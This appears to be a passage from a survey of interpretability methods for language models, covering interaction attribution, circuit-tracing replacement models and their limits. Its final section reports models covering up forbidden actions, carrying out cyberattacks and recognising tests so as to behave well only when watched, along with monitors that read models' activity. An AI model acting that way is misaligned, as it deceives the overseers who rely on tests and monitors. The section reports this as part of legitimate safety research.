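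Listing all combinations works about as well as SPEX when it is feasible. For HotpotQA examples with 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate with every pair and triple reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. The advantage of SPEX is that it still runs when there are too many combinations to list.

Kang and colleagues also studied an altered trolley problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got wrong 92 per cent of the time. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Shapley values gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative attributions, while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the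 failure rate to almost zero. This is evidence that "trolley" alone was not the cause. But replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked too, so the result does not establish a four-word interaction.

### Boosted trees as the surrogate

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that if a set of features has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they removed one feature at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients, and more than 80 per cent of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest. Rules that require several features to be present always satisfy this assumption, because all their coefficients are equal in size.

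Boosted trees suit this structure because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX queries the language model on randomly masked copies of the prompt, fits boosted trees to the outputs, calculates the trees' coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the fit. The tests used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ queries, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a text of 300 words. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Across four data sets, its fit was roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than the lasso's. The lasso stopped improving with more queries, as expected if its remaining error comes from interactions.

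The trees did badly in a simulation where the output depended on ten random sets of five features and their smaller subsets had no effect. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees do not fit the model well, the interactions they contain may not reflect the model's reasoning.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that even perfectly calculated coefficients in ProxySPEX would describe the trees instead of the original model. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can then add an estimate of the interactions in the trees' errors. It was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 varied data sets.

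However, this correction becomes unreliable when there are many features. With $d$ features, the bound on its variance for interactions among up to $k$ features grows as $d^{k-1}$ divided by the number of queries. With 1,000 features, users would need far more than 1,000 queries to correct pairs and far more than a million to correct triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For long prompts, users therefore usually have to rely on the trees' own interactions, without the correction.

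*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also finds that interactions in language models are highly sparse in practice, so few of them matter. It notes, however, that extracting them still takes exponential computation in the worst case.

Each query also takes more compute when the prompt is longer. *Focus-LIME* (2026) considers a fixed limit on the total amount of text that the model processes. If a prompt becomes ten times longer, the same limit allows a tenth as many queries, spread over ten times as many features, so each feature gets a hundredth as many. *Focus-LIME* describes the resulting explanations as indistinguishable from noise and uses a proxy model to choose a better neighbourhood. Its argument assumes that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of features, but this is not true if few features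 matter and the lasso can find them.

### Removing one passage at a time

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing each passage while keeping all the others. This is a local quantity, and the obvious way to measure it takes one evaluation per passage. They prove that, under an assumption called stability, the number of evaluations needs to grow only as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, regardless of the prompt's length. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

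The method varies the model's attention to each passage continuously instead of switching the passage on or off. A single backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output changes with attention to each passage. These rates can give a poor estimate of the effect of blocking attention to a passage entirely, so the method also estimates the curvature and higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions. It needs access to the network's internals, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary query.

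Stability requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly and the sum of the squared slopes to stay bounded as the prompt grows. If that sum is at most 1, no more than 100 passages can have a slope of 0.1 or more, however long the prompt is. The guarantee therefore depends on few passages having a large effect.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a prompt of 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The estimated terms shrank across the four orders they measured, as stability requires. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary queries might have been faster. It provides little evidence about long prompts or the much larger models in use by late 2026.

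### Odd prompts and fixed answers

A surrogate can predict all these outputs accurately and still misleadingly explain the original answer. One reason is that deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining text, just as deleting "not" changes the meaning of "not bad". Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The second sentence's attribution therefore reflects both the loss of a fact about Charlie and the addition of a false statement about John.

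SPEX and ProxySPEX replace removed words with a placeholder, which produces even stranger prompts. A randomly masked copy of a 1,000-word text typically has between 470 and 530 placeholders. The $R^2$ values in the table measure how well SPEX predicts the model's behaviour on such texts, not how well it predicts the effect of deleting one sentence from a readable prompt.

Keeping the answer fixed causes a different error. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.1. Removing a sentence that asks for short answers changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7. The original answer is now much less likely, so the sentence gets a large attribution, even though the model names Paris just as often as before. Small changes also accumulate in long answers. If the probability of each of 100 words falls by 1 per cent, the probability of the whole answer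 falls by 63 per cent. To find out what the model would answer after a removal, a user has to generate new answers, which takes more computation.

The earlier part of an answer can also hide the influence of the prompt. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence. If that sentence stays fixed, deleting the birth year from the prompt may barely affect the probability of the second sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for the age. The same problem would arise with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, if the reasoning stays fixed while the prompt changes.

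Readers may also mistake an attribution for a citation. A sentence that correctly states a fact gets a low attribution if the model learned that fact in training and does not rely on the prompt for it, and a sentence that the model misread can get a high one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this difference to help a model check its answers. On two sets of 1,000 questions, Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when it saw only the highest-ranked sources than when it saw the whole context.

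### Reading a list of interactions

An explanation with 80 to 200 interactions is far longer than those from most methods, which show about five features. The individual coefficients are also hard to interpret. In the example of an answer that needs two sentences, a reader would see −1/4 for each sentence and 1/4 for the pair, and would have to combine them to work out that both sentences are needed. A standard conversion turns these numbers into a single term of 1 that applies when both sentences are present. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than separate attributions.

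Comparisons with human judgement do not establish whether the interactions SPEX finds are correct. On HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this comparison does not test whether SPEX's logical combinations make sense to people, because the annotators marked only a flat set of text. The annotations also show what a person would need to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used.

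Although the fitted surrogate may contain many interactions, Butler and colleagues use it to find the few features whose joint removal should change the output most. A user can check the predicted change by removing those features and querying the model once more. On average, removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen by the lasso.

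## Surrogates for the inside of large networks

LIME's formulas do not include the number of parameters, so a larger network is harder to approximate from the outside only if its output is rougher or its features interact more. Size matters directly when the surrogate must also approximate the network's internal steps. LIME cannot do this, because two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation from the same perturbed inputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. A surrogate for the internal steps could distinguish the two networks, but a deeper network has more steps to approximate, and each approximation depends on the ones before it.

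### Building a replacement model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these numbers in two ways. Attention copies information from one token to another, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

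Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the MLPs of two Anthropic models with more readable parts. One was an 18-layer research model and the other was Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran the original model on a large amount of text and recorded the input $x^\ell$ and the output $y^\ell$ of the MLP in each layer $\ell$.
2. They trained millions of new units to reproduce those outputs, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive at any one token.
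3. They ran the model again with the reconstructed outputs $\hat y^\ell$ in place of the real ones and left attention unchanged.

The activity of the units in a layer and the reconstruction are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrices $W$ are learned, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$ because a unit can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The paper calls the units "features", but they are parts of the network, not of the input. Researchers label a unit by reading the passages that activate it most. As in LIME, the result is a short weighted sum, because few units are active per token. In the largest version for the 18-layer model, about 88 of the 10 million units are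 active per token, and for Haiku, about 235 of 30 million are.

The average reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. This fits the idea that more capable models are harder to imitate internally, but the two replacements also differed in their training data and number of units. With all its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

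The computation needed to train the units rises steeply with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for an open model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger model has 4.5 times the parameters but needs 18 times the computation, partly because they assume more units and more text for it.

### Why the corrected copy always matches

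A replacement model that gives a different answer cannot explain the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the reconstruction error in every layer and add it back as a constant, so that $\hat y^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the lists of numbers. The corrected replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

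This match would occur however poor the reconstruction was. Suppose the function is again $x_1x_2$ and the replacement is $x_1 + x_2$. At $(2, 1)$, the function outputs 2 and the replacement outputs 3, so adding an error term of −1 makes them equal. If the input moves to $(2.1, 1.1)$ and the error term stays fixed, the function rises by 0.31 but the corrected replacement rises by only 0.2. A replacement that always outputs 0 would also match at $(2, 1)$, with an error term of 2, although it contains no information about the function.

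Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee that the corrected copy uses the same mechanisms as the original network. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is slightly generous, because a tangent matches the function's slopes as well as its value, while a constant error term guarantees only the value.

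The corrected copy yields an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the possible outputs. Because attention is frozen, the input to each unit is a plain sum, and every link in the graph has an exact weight. For example, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, units for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate units that promote the first letter of each word, and these promote "DAG".

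The error terms show how much of the calculation the graph leaves unexplained. Two scores measure this:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' direct input that comes from tokens or learned units instead of error terms, with influential nodes counting more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can follow all the way back to the prompt.

In one example, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence started at error terms, which are unexplained.

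The full graph is too large to read because it can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Shrinking it reduces completeness, just as limiting LIME to five features reduces fidelity. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

### How errors accumulate over the layers

Suppose the approximation of each layer keeps 95 per cent of the relevant information and the losses compound. After 30 layers, 21 per cent ($0.95^{30}$) is left, and after 100 layers, 0.6 per cent is left. To keep 80 per cent after 30 layers, each layer would have to keep 99.3 per cent.

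Losses do not necessarily multiply from layer to layer. If they did, and each of the 17 MLPs in the 18-layer model kept 88.5 per cent (the complement of its reconstruction error), only 12.5 per cent would be left at the end. Yet the replacement's most likely token matched the original's half the time. Each layer adds to the running lists instead of overwriting them, so information can bypass a badly approximated MLP. A distorted output can also have the same most likely token as the original. However, errors in early layers give later units inputs unlike those they were trained on, which can make the later errors larger.

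The graph scores do show losses building up along a path. Ameisen and colleagues also built a version in which each unit writes only to its own layer, so the graph needs more steps to get from the prompt to the output. On the same example, this version's completeness was 0.78, close to the cross-layer version's 0.80, but its replacement score was only 0.37, compared with 0.61. On another prompt, they give average path lengths of 3.7 steps for this version and 2.3 for the cross-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ and $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$, close to the measured replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

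Replacing even a single layer can considerably damage a model's performance. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, uses learned units to reconstruct a layer's activity from that same activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in a reply but noted that it is difficult to convert a loss of accuracy into compute.

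### Changing a unit and watching the consequences

The corrected copy matches the original by construction, so a meaningful test has to change something. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each unit's contribution in the original model and measured how much the activity of later units changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They point out that frozen attention almost guarantees that direct links pass such tests, so only indirect effects are informative.

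In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have exactly this error ($2 - 2 \times 0.8$), so at this layer the copy probably gets the size about right and the direction partly wrong. Over further layers, the direction gets gradually worse and the size can become wildly wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause the errors in size.

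Using more units lowered the reconstruction error and raised the share of matching tokens, but it did not solve this problem. The largest sets of units were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an effect and clearly worse at predicting its size. Better fidelity came with somewhat lower faithfulness, as it sometimes does for LIME.

Some specific mechanisms nevertheless passed clear tests. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits and others handle the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activity of the units for a last digit of 6, Haiku's output changed from 95 to 98, with high confidence. The approximate size stayed the same, and the last digit changed to match 9 + 9. But reversing the units for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

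Ameisen and colleagues often had to push units to negative values, rather than just switch them off, to change an answer. They suspect that the units capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a graph look more accurate than a single planned test would. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a unit's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour, which is further evidence that the connections carry real information.

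Freezing attention also leaves some behaviour unexplained. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to fill this gap by replacing attention as well as the MLPs, though only in GPT-2, a small model by current standards.

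### When familiar data hides the difference

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified network can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. They trained a two-layer language model on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing lists of numbers, one for each position.

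Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four dimensions, which they chose using 1,000 training strings. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the simplified model matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it because the four dimensions left out something the original needed for those patterns.

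A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, a rule that does not depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

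Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on three other languages. The simplified models were less faithful on the unfamiliar code, and the drop tended to be larger for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for predictions supported by many nearby clues.

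Users of replacement models face the same risk, because unusual prompts are often the ones that need explaining. In *Circuit Tracing*, Haiku refused a malware request that a user had disguised by scrambling its capitals and letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The error terms made this failure visible, but users of a simplified model without them, like those of Friedman and colleagues, get no such warning.

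A readable explanation is not necessarily evidence of faithfulness either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. Ameisen and colleagues did this on a small scale by checking that a unit's influence in the graph predicts the effect of removing it better than its activity alone does.

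### Reading the original neurons

If a network's own neurons were readable, no replacement would be needed and the reconstruction error would disappear. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that they are readable. From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, which would mean that larger networks are not inherently less readable.

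Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence that led researchers to train replacement units. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, which many took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. The same summary gives two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

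In *Circuit Tracing*, graphs built from the strongest original neurons did worse than graphs built from learned units on every measure. Cammarata used newer models and better tools for interpreting neurons, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But even a reader who knows what most neurons respond to still has to understand how thousands of them combine on a particular prompt.

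Leaving out weak neurons also makes a model's predictions worse. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a companion result from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. This result may be less impressive when measured in compute, as Bushnaq suggests. If ten times more training compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, a rise of 2.9 per cent equals losing over 40 per cent of the compute. testingthewaters adds that no one outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

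### The turn to partial explanations

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. The team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

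Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but mostly cites urgent needs. Models have misbehaved in ways that require investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

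A partial explanation can be enough for such purposes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They needed to understand only this direction, not the whole network, and they could check the result in the model's behaviour.

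Other partial tools translate internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe the activity at a token in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. However, the training rewards only the reconstruction, so a false description would be rewarded as much as a true one if the second copy could reconstruct the same activity from it. The descriptions therefore need independent checks even when the reconstruction is accurate.

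Simple linear surrogates are useful here too. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. Researchers obtain each map by averaging the network's slopes over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. They group similar activity, fit a separate map to each group and combine the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups with poor results. The new map reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. The surrogate's quality depends on which points enter the average, as it does with LIME's kernel.

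These tools are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If a description mentions that the model suspects it is being tested, researchers can look for further evidence, but if no description mentions it, the tool may have missed it. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on its models on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
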